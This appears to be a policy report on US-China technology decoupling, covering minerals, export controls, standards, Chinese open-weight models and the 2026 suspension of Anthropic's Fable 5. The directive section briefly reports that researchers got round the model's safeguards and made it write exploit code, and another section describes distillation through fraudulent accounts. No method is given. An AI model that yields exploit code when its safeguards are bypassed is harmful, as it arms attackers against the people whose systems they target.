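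Progress will differ by metal. The United States agreed in October 2025 to help finance a gallium refinery in Western Australia with a capacity of 100 tonnes a year, over five times annual American consumption. One plant of that size could greatly weaken China's leverage over gallium if it operates reliably and sells to American buyers. Korea Zinc plans to start operating a smelter in Tennessee in 2029 that would produce gallium, germanium, antimony and other metals.

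Replacing Chinese magnets will take longer. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025, so heavy rare earths can be produced outside China. MP Materials' new factory is due to start up in 2028 and would raise the company's capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, only a few per cent of Chinese output. The United States could therefore supply its weapons makers before the end of the decade, but its carmakers will probably still depend on China in 2030.

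China can delay these projects by withholding equipment, as it threatened to do when it put MP Materials on its export control list. A long truce could also delay them by making Chinese supplies cheap and reliable again, unless governments keep funding alternatives that companies no longer urgently need.

### What happened to companies under export controls

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the clearest study of how Chinese companies respond, examines a 2007 U.S. rule restricting exports to China of dual-use goods with military applications. Officials first proposed to control 77 categories of goods, then removed 18 after a review. The study compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with those that had imported only the removed ones, and counts only the additional change in the first group as an effect of the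 rule.

Affected companies' imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent, and their imports from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The companies' research and development (R&D) spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Domestic suppliers of the restricted goods increased their patent applications in the relevant technologies by 361 per cent, from a low base.

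The comparison is imperfect because officials removed goods partly for their lower military value, and companies that imported such goods might have developed differently anyway. Liu and colleagues checked for this by matching similar companies, and the results held. A bigger difficulty is applying their findings to today's chips, because a patent is not a working product and most goods on the 2007 list were much easier to reproduce than an EUV machine.

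Studies of the Entity List have less consistent results. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) uses financial records from 2012 to 2024 to compare listed companies with others before and after each listing. Revenue fell by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but the listed companies were no more likely to become insolvent. The true losses may be smaller, because the records do not show whether companies moved business to new, unlisted affiliates.

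Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that companies on Chinese stock exchanges filed more patents and spent more on R&D after they were added to the list. Other economists have found that listed companies produced fewer and lower-quality patents, with the whole decline among those that had previously worked with American inventors. The results may differ because the studies used different samples and counted patents differently. They also suggest that a listing does more damage to companies that relied on American partners for knowledge as well as goods.

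Restrictions can also change what kind of research companies do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers copied open AI software projects to build on them. Around major U.S. policy events, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for American ones. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into making AI run on less computing power. DeepSeek and others released popular models during the same years, so American policy may explain only part of the change.

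Export controls also hurt American companies. CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York which found that the controls wiped out $130 billion of American companies' market value and reduced their bank lending, profits and employment. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of the recent chip controls on innovation. American chipmakers may have made up for lost Chinese sales by meeting the enormous demand for AI elsewhere.

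American chip companies would find a complete break with China harder to absorb than partial restrictions. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a hypothetical end to all American chip sales to China and estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. South Korean companies would gain $21 billion in sales and Chinese companies only $9 billion. In this model, most of the business goes to third countries, so a unilateral ban would harm American companies without helping Chinese ones much.

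### Lessons from CoCom

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies imposed similar restrictions on the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which limited sales of military and dual-use technology from 1949 to 1994. Its members were Japan and most NATO countries, and it operated by informal agreement rather than treaty.

Estimates of CoCom's effect are modest. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, judged in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The historian Philip Hanson concluded that CoCom "probably" constrained Soviet military development. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, cautions that the effect of the controls is hard to separate from that of Soviet inefficiency. The Soviet Union obtained a good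 deal of Western technology through smuggling, espionage and third countries, but struggled to use it widely.

The article draws three lessons for policy on China:

- **Lists of controlled goods grow.** CoCom began by concentrating on goods with clear military uses, but officials gradually turned to the know-how behind them. One American report even favoured controls on ordinary computers because they would make Soviet society better prepared for advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to cheat.
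- **Technology leaks.** In the 1980s, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers. China has more trading partners through which to obtain restricted goods, and its companies are better at using and improving them.
- **Allies quarrel over the cost.** CoCom's members agreed that the Soviet Union threatened them, yet they still argued about enforcement. America's current partners trade far more with China and feel less threatened by it.

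These lessons support narrow controls, but CoCom is an imperfect guide to the current ones. It covered technologies with many producers, while only one company makes EUV machines. Chips also improve so quickly that a delay of a few years can leave a buyer several generations behind. On the other hand, China's large market lets Huawei sell inferior chips in quantities no Soviet manufacturer could have matched and use the income to fund better ones.

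### Whether chip controls work

People who disagree about the effects of controls are often addressing different claims: that controls slow China now, that they speed up Chinese self-sufficiency, or that the United States gains overall. The first two can both be true, and neither settles whether the third is true.

There is strong evidence that controls are slowing China now. Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand because it lacks foreign memory and lithography machines. Pham and Scholten put China's share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 15 per cent and America's at 74, a ratio of about five to one. That gap is much narrower than the one between Huawei and Nvidia because the shares include all the computing power each country has, whoever made the chips. China's position would therefore worsen if it lost access to foreign chips and had to rely on its own.

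The evidence that controls speed up self-sufficiency is good but uneven. Chinese suppliers have gained market share quickly, and the 2007 rule raised R&D spending and patents. But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and it blocked the H200 after Washington had approved it, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. More spending also does not guarantee results in the hardest technologies, such as EUV.

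Whether the United States gains overall depends partly on how long its advantage lasts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China could add 40 units of computing power in the first year under open trade, and 10 per cent more each year after that. Under controls, it would add only 10 units in the first year, but its yearly additions would grow by 40 per cent a year because its own industry would develop faster. China would then add less under controls for the first six years and more from the seventh. If the growth rate under controls were 25 per cent, the crossover would take about eleven years. A policy can therefore succeed for years and still leave China stronger later.

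Epoch AI projects that any such crossover in AI chips would come well after 2030. That timing favours controls if the next few years matter most, but less so if the rivalry lasts for decades. Lost sales, friction with allies and Chinese retaliation also count against the controls, but a comparison of computing power doesn't include them. Pham and Scholten think the frequent reversals in current policy encourage China to find substitutes without denying it chips for long.

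### How far trade has really split

Direct trade between the two countries has fallen sharply. American goods imports from China fell from $505 billion in 2017 to just over $300 billion in 2025, and from 21.6 per cent of all American goods imports to about 9 per cent. Over the same period, the United States bought much more from other countries. Its imports from Vietnam, for example, rose from $46 billion in 2017 to $137 billion in 2024.

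Some of the new trade still depends on China. Suppose an American retailer used to buy a device from a Chinese factory for $100, and Chinese work and parts made up $75 of the price. It now buys the device from Vietnam, where workers assemble it from $55 worth of Chinese parts. In trade statistics, the retailer's imports from China have fallen to zero, but its reliance on Chinese production has fallen by only 27 per cent. A Chinese ban on exporting the parts would still stop the Vietnamese factory.

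In some cases, production has at least moved to a different factory. In others, exporters send finished Chinese goods through a third country and only change the label. The two are hard to distinguish in product statistics because both appear as rising imports from China and rising exports to the United States. A similar pattern appears when a Vietnamese company uses Chinese goods at home and exports its own. Researchers therefore need individual companies' records to measure rerouting accurately.

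In *Global Supply Chains: The Looming "Great Reallocation"* (2023), the economists Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor found that when China's share of American imports of a product fell by 5 percentage points, prices rose by 9.8 per cent for imports from Vietnam and 3.2 per cent for those from Mexico. They also doubted that the shift away from direct imports from China had reduced American reliance on supply chains linked to China. American buyers may therefore be paying more for supplies that Beijing can still interrupt.

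Trade in restricted technology has split more sharply, though other suppliers have filled some gaps. American chip exports to China fell after the recent controls, while the European Union and other producers exported more chipmaking equipment. Chinese companies also get AI chips through smugglers and foreign data centres, and restricted minerals have reached the United States through third countries. Each side can therefore keep using the other's products even when official trade between them falls to nearly zero.

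Washington has also tried to close these routes for ordinary goods. Abdullah and colleagues describe duties on solar cells from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, countries that American officials see as possible "backdoors" for Chinese products. In 2025, the Trump administration announced a 40 per cent tariff on goods that exporters had rerouted to avoid duties. The order set no threshold for how much Chinese content would make a Vietnamese product count as Chinese, and it relied on emergency powers that the courts later ruled did not authorise tariffs.

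## How technical standards and software split

A split in technical standards is harder to reverse than a restriction on chips or minerals. Trade can recover within months if governments lift a restriction, but after a split in standards, companies on each side go on designing products that do not work with the other's. A *technical standard* is a specification that many companies follow so that their products fit together or pass the same tests. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives the example of bank cards. One international standard sets their size and thickness, and others cover the electrical contacts and the magnetic strip, so a card from one country works in another country's cash machines.

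Companies compete to shape standards because everyone who follows a standard has to pay royalties to the companies whose patented technology it requires.

### Committees, markets and governments

Some standards come from formal bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover most industries, and each country takes part through one national body. The members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, are governments, but companies can join its technical work. Companies take part directly in 3GPP, the partnership that writes standards for mobile networks. Engineers propose, debate and amend a draft until enough of them accept it, and companies can then choose whether to follow the standard. Reaching agreement takes from eighteen months to three years or longer, according to the Carnegie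 Endowment.

Other standards arise from use rather than committee approval. CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its chips, became a standard because so many programmers learned it. Competitors now have to offer something compatible or persuade those programmers to learn a different system.

Governments can also impose standards or shut products out of their markets. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) explains that the European Union presumes an AI system complies with its AI Act if the system meets the relevant European standards. In 2023, after a security review, China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. Voluntary standards can become compulsory in practice if customers require them. In 2025, China published a voluntary standard for grading how well organisations manage AI risks. SESEC, a European project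 that follows Chinese standards, expects large Chinese customers to start asking foreign suppliers for such a grade (*SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates*, 2026).

### How losing access creates a rival standard

Like a payment network, a standard becomes more useful as others adopt it, because they write compatible software, fix faults and train new staff. A small example shows how a ban can turn an inferior standard into a lasting one. Suppose that 100 companies, half of them Chinese, use standard A, and that each company's benefit in points is

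Benefit = quality of the standard + number of other users

Standard A has a quality of 30, and a new Chinese standard B has a quality of 10. A company using A gets 30 + 99 = 129 points. If it alone switched to B, it would get 10 points, so no company switches.

Washington then cuts the 50 Chinese companies off from A. If they all adopt B, each gets 10 + 49 = 59 points, which is far less than before but better than nothing. The companies that still use A also lose, because each now gets only 30 + 49 = 79.

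Suppose Washington later lifts the ban, and rewriting its software for A takes 25 points off a company's total. A Chinese company that returned to A alone would get 30 + 50 − 25 = 55 points, less than the 59 it gets by staying. If all 50 returned together, each would get 104, but none of them gains by going first.

B may also improve with use. If its quality rose to 35, Chinese companies would get 84 points from it, and none would go back to A on its own even if switching were free. A company in a third country choosing for the first time would get 85 points from B and 80 from A. Just after the split, it would have got 60 from B.

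All this assumes the Chinese companies choose the same replacement. If they split evenly among five incompatible ones, each company would get only 10 + 9 = 19 points.

### CUDA, CANN and the connections between chips

Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, includes a programming language and libraries of tested routines, and works only with Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. A developer who moves from CUDA to CANN must rewrite and retune the parts of a program that control the chip directly, with fewer ready-made routines to use and fewer experienced colleagues to ask. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia, which suggests how much these difficulties can matter.

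Most AI developers rarely write CUDA themselves, though. They use PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta, and Huawei maintains an adapter that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend chips. The adapter helps Chinese companies leave Nvidia now, and would help them return if they could buy its chips freely again. In August 2025, Huawei said it would make CANN open source so that outsiders could improve it.

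Chinese chipmakers have not agreed on a single replacement for CUDA. Cambricon and Moore Threads each have their own software, which leaves China closer to the 19 points in the example than to the 59. In April 2026, more than 80 experts from 50 organisations met in Beijing to review ten draft standards for AI chips and computing. One draft described a common way to program chips from different makers. SESEC reports that feedback on this draft was overwhelmingly negative because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements. Seven of the ten drafts are only guidance documents, which SESEC takes as a sign that the technology is still immature.

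The technologies that connect chips are dividing only partly by country. Nvidia has its own system, NVLink. AMD, Google, Microsoft and others formed the UALink consortium in 2024 to develop an open alternative. In 2025, Alibaba joined the board of this American-led consortium, while Huawei, another large Chinese company, published the specifications of its rival system, UnifiedBus.

RISC-V, an open instruction set (the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out), has kept users in both countries. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010, and anyone can use it without buying a licence. Its governing foundation moved to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. Chinese companies value it because, unlike the dominant instruction sets, it has no owner who could withdraw it. For the same reason, some members of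 Congress have asked the U.S. government to restrict American work on it. If they succeeded, American engineers would lose influence over a standard that Chinese companies could still use.

### The precedent of Huawei and 5G

China had already tried its own mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, for third-generation (3G) networks. The government assigned it to China Mobile, the country's largest carrier. Few foreign companies made phones for the standard, so China Mobile's customers had fewer phones to choose from than its competitors' customers did.

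For 5G, Chinese companies instead worked through 3GPP. In 2016, engineers there had to choose the codes that correct transmission errors. They picked polar codes, which Huawei favoured, for control signals and another type, strongly backed by Qualcomm and other companies, for data. Huawei's patents thus became part of a standard adopted worldwide.

American officials were more worried about Huawei's equipment than about the standard. In 2012, the House Intelligence Committee warned that Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks, but small and rural carriers kept buying from them because the equipment was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment, according to a 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Australia barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and in 2020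 Britain told carriers to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027.

These bans split the market for equipment but left the standard intact. The same phone works on a Huawei network in one country and an Ericsson network in another. Ericsson and Nokia follow the same standard as Huawei, so carriers could buy from them instead. Replacing Huawei's equipment was expensive, but it would have been much harder if Huawei had used its own standard.

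The Entity List almost weakened the American position in standards. After BIS added Huawei in May 2019, American companies were unsure whether discussing technology in a meeting that Huawei attended would count as an illegal export. Some of their engineers participated less, while Huawei's continued as before. In June 2020, BIS authorised companies to share certain technology with Huawei to develop standards.

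Phone software split, as expected from the example above. The listing cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps and services, so Huawei developed its own operating system. Jin and colleagues describe how other developers and companies could build on OpenHarmony, the open-source version. Since 2024, the newest versions of Huawei's system have not run Android apps directly, so developers must write separate apps to reach its users.

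### Whether China dominates the standards bodies

China manages its standards work centrally. According to the Dutch think tank Clingendael, the Standardization Administration of China sets the strategy and represents the country in ISO and IEC, while the industry ministry represents it in the ITU. Clingendael sees standards as a basis for long-term Chinese dominance. China also has a national AI committee that mirrors SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. More than 400 people attended the national committee's meetings in December 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2026). The state has offered companies subsidies or tax credits based on how many experts they send abroad or proposals they submit.

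The United States leaves more of this work to companies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, represents the country in ISO. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promises to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. But *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) finds that the plan offers no diplomatic agenda of its own and that the administration has cut the State Department's staff and budget for cyber diplomacy.

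China's participation has certainly grown, but other countries still hold most of the leading positions:

| Measure | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership positions in ISO | 21 in 1998, 373 in 2023 | OECD countries held 84% in 2023 |
| ISO committees in which it is a full participant | 465 about 20 years ago, 763 in 2024 | More than any major Western country |
| IEC secretariats, 2024 | 15 | Germany 38, United States 27 |
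| Contributions to ITU telecommunications standards | 4% in 2002, 55% in 2021 | Figures count Chinese companies |

The United States Studies Centre compiled these figures and took the last row from another study. More recently, the state newspaper China Daily reported the head of ISO as saying that about 99 per cent of its technical committees include Chinese experts and that China leads around 10 per cent of them. The United States holds more than 100 ISO or joint ISO and IEC secretariats, according to ANSI.

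Voting rules also limit what one country can do. SC 42 has 48 participating members, according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and each has one vote. An ISO draft generally fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If only those 48 members voted and none abstained, 13 could block a Chinese proposal. China therefore has to persuade other members, which is easier if its experts attend every meeting and write the first drafts.

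Recent decisions suggest that the United States and China both have influence. In November 2025, China hosted a meeting of JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, in Chengdu. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* reports that Chinese delegates there promoted a new group on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's structure. In January 2026, ISO's management board appointed ANSI's nominee, Laura Lindsay, to chair JTC 1 from 2027 to 2029, according to the Japanese Standards Association's *2026年にTMB（技術管理評議会）により採択された決議* (2026).

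The ITU is the main exception. A study for the U.S. government found that American companies considered the rules of ISO and IEC robust, but participants complained that the ITU's telecommunications groups received dozens of low-quality proposals. China has not always succeeded even at the ITU. In 2019, Huawei and several Chinese partners proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and the ITU did not adopt it.

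The claim that China dominates standards is therefore wrong for ISO and IEC and partly right for the ITU. The United States Studies Centre finds that China has fewer leading positions than its patents and scientific papers would suggest. But China subsidises both, so the comparison may overstate how much influence it has yet to gain.

### Competition to supply other countries

Many countries will adopt a standard by buying a system that uses it. The United States wants them to buy American hardware, data services, models, security and applications as a package. A programme that began under an executive order lets groups of companies offer such packages with government support. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, which runs the programme, says it wants the next generation of AI infrastructure to use "American technology, standards, and values".

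Companies submitted 78 applications by the summer of 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that American diplomats will show foreign governments a "menu" of the groups' packages. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) Companies in the chosen groups get faster export-control reviews and priority when they seek federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for support for a single deal without offering every part of the system.

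Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government might only be approving sales companies would have made anyway. Wealthy buyers do not obviously need the programme. The Commerce Department (2026) announced a separate agreement in November that allows Qatar to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips. Support would make more difference in countries that cannot easily afford American systems, where Chinese companies also compete hardest on price. In the example above, a discount of a little over 20 points would be enough to make a newcomer choose B just after the split.

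China's earlier strategy was to export infrastructure. Basu describes how Chinese companies sold 5G networks and facial-recognition systems across Asia, Africa and Latin America, often at lower prices than Western competitors, which gave them influence over the technical standards in those systems. Beijing now also wants to shape the rules for AI. In July 2026, it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 28 other countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

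WAICO does not replace ISO or the ITU. Basu expected China to use it to agree with members on positions they would then support at the United Nations. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that if members also adopted Chinese rules for AI, Chinese exporters would already comply, while American ones would face extra costs. But joining does not commit a country to Chinese technology. Basu found that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively and wanted to keep working with the United States and Europe.

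American policy may make WAICO more attractive. Indonesia and Brazil were founding members, and four months later the United States put both on its list of five countries that need licences for advanced AI chips. A government that has just lost easy access to American hardware has reason to doubt that a complete American system would be a safe purchase.

### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

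Chinese open-weight models have spread faster than Chinese chips because they are cheap to try and can run on American hardware. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Jin and colleagues found evidence for part of this loop. Within each size class, developers' best adaptations of open models repeatedly matched or beat the original releases.

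American companies also use Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters built a document-review model on Qwen for work it had previously done with Anthropic's Claude. The legal technology company Harvey based its newest model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before Kimi K3 appeared in July.

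Total use of Chinese open models is hard to measure. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use these models at broadly similar rates, and that researchers at American companies use them too. Yet American patents almost never mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid disclosing Chinese models in legal documents, which would mean that patents understate their use.

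On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the two House committees published their report on this trend. They had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to a summary of the report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The companies chose Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairmen concede that no American open-weight model competes at that price and performance.

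They fear a repeat of the Huawei experience. They say Beijing supports developers that sell at a loss, and customers come to rely on the models before the terms get worse. Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The report also warns that companies may not know which products contain a Chinese model, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and pass it on. Replacing one can take months of work.

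The comparison with Huawei fits some of these risks better than others. Airbnb runs its Qwen models on servers in the United States, so Alibaba does not automatically see what customers type, and the panopticon effect is weak. The chokepoint effect is also weak, because Alibaba cannot switch off a copy that Airbnb has already downloaded, and many Qwen models carry a licence that their developer cannot revoke. Alibaba could withhold the next version, which would hurt more as the old one became outdated. A model could also have hidden faults, such as writing insecure code or giving slanted answers in ways that ordinary tests miss, even if its developer never contacted the user again.

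Switching models is also easier than replacing telecommunications equipment. A company can keep its own data and tests and use them to adapt another model, as Thomson Reuters has shown. A company would become more dependent on its current model if it built many products around that model's peculiarities, or if American alternatives remained much more expensive.

The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in each product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). An inventory would help companies regardless of how serious the larger threat is, because they cannot replace a model they do not know they have. A ban would go further and split software through regulation. A software company with both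 federal and private customers might have to maintain two versions of its product or stop using Chinese models altogether.

Subsidising American open models would reduce dependence on Chinese models without forcing anyone to switch. Congress was already advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

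### Where standards remain shared

China and the United States still write many standards together. Both are voting members of ISO/IEC JTC 1, and American delegates attended its Chengdu meeting. China's 2025 standard for AI risk management draws on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, which Europe has also adopted. SESEC expects that much of the work European companies have done to prepare for the AI Act will also count in China. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reports that the chair of the European committee on AI standards spoke at a standards forum in Shanghai in July 2026.

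Chinese companies also adopt American standards when they are allowed to. In 2024, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to other software. Alibaba began supporting it within months so that its customers could use tools others had already written. American companies benefit too, because a tool built for one model can reach users of another.

These examples are evidence against a general split, but they mostly concern rules that a company can adopt without buying anything from the other country. The mobile standards and RISC-V have many contributors and no single owner, and both countries still use them. CUDA and Google's phone services each belong to one company, and Washington could cut Chinese customers off from them. The clearest splits have therefore followed American restrictions on particular products.

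Countries that use the same document can still end up with different requirements. China's risk standard also lists "information cocoons", feeds that show people only what they already like, among its core safety risks. A company could therefore follow the shared parts of the standard and still have to change its product for China.

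## Access to frontier AI models as a source of leverage

Customers of a closed AI model, unlike users of an open-weight one, never receive a copy. They send each request to the provider's servers, so the provider can end their access by refusing them. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, recorded such a cut-off on 12 June 2026 with a script that sent a greeting to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about once a minute. The model answered just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time, and a minute later the script received an error message.

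The provider also sees what its customers ask. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A model served this way therefore has both a chokepoint effect and a panopticon effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?*

Access to frontier AI models is a weaker chokepoint than SWIFT in one respect, because a software company that loses one model can switch to another without waiting for others to switch too. How much it loses depends on how much better the first model was than the best one it can still use. If it switches to another American model, though, the U.S. government could also restrict access to that one.

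### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company made Fable available to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a second model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

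BIS can use an "is-informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without first publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named China and Russia as the main concerns, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

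Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

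If Anthropic is right, the cut-off did not keep anything in the Amazon report from foreign attackers. But the company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and had not gone through an interagency review. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* reports, from a single source, that officials may also have acted out of fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could copy its abilities.

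On 26 June, Commerce allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted all the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

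The settlement also gave Washington more information. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to powerful new models, notice of significant misuse, and its threat reports before publication. An executive order of 2 June had already invited all developers to share models up to 30 days before release. Sharing is voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

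### What allies lost

The MP Al Carns wrote on social media that British researchers had been studying the new model and hospitals had been piloting it (quoted in Euronews, 2026). The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

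Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the directive was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, as many European politicians called it. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for all users, including Americans, and turned to export law because nothing else would work as quickly. Export law applies to foreigners, so the order did too. This account fits the public record better than the politicians' does, but it should not reassure allies much, because a dispute between Washington and one American company cut off hospitals in Britain, whether or not anyone intended it.

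The directive took little access away from China because Anthropic already refused to sell Claude there or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese users lost only the access they had obtained by deception. Most of the lawful foreign customers who lost access were in countries that Washington had no stated reason to fear.

### Why export law fits models badly

Export law works best on an item that crosses a border at a particular moment. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things a government might try to control instead:

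- **The weights.** These fit the law most easily, and BIS had a control category for them until November 2026. But a closed model's weights never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.
- **Dangerous outputs.** The law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include code for a cyberattack. To justify blocking every request on this ground, the government would have to show that the provider's filters do not work.
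- **Access to the running model.** A control on access stops foreign use most directly but has the weakest legal basis, because BIS had long advised that remote use is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Even with clear legal authority, a provider would struggle to apply a nationality rule because it can estimate where a request comes from but not the user's citizenship. Nationality is also a poor indicator of whether a user is dangerous. Christakis points out that the directive applied to a French engineer protecting a power grid but not to an American cybercriminal.

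Copying can also weaken the leverage that comes from controlling access to frontier models. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and Washington had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski expect similar difficulty controlling open-weight models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Competitors can also gain some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

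### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model on them. This costs less than teaching the weaker model to solve the same problems in other ways. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude:

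| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, data pointing to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision | Account data matching senior employees' public profiles |
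| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Account data, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

The developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging some 700 exchanges each. Many of the accounts came through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and so learned what a competitor was trying to build before the product was released. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

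This evidence is detailed, but it comes from the accuser, and outsiders cannot check the logs. OpenAI made similar allegations about DeepSeek in a letter to Congress that month, according to Defense One (2026). The number of exchanges also does not show how much each developer gained. DeepSeek, the most prominent of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but acknowledges that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any Chinese developer's work. China's embassy in Washington rejected "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies", Newsday reports.

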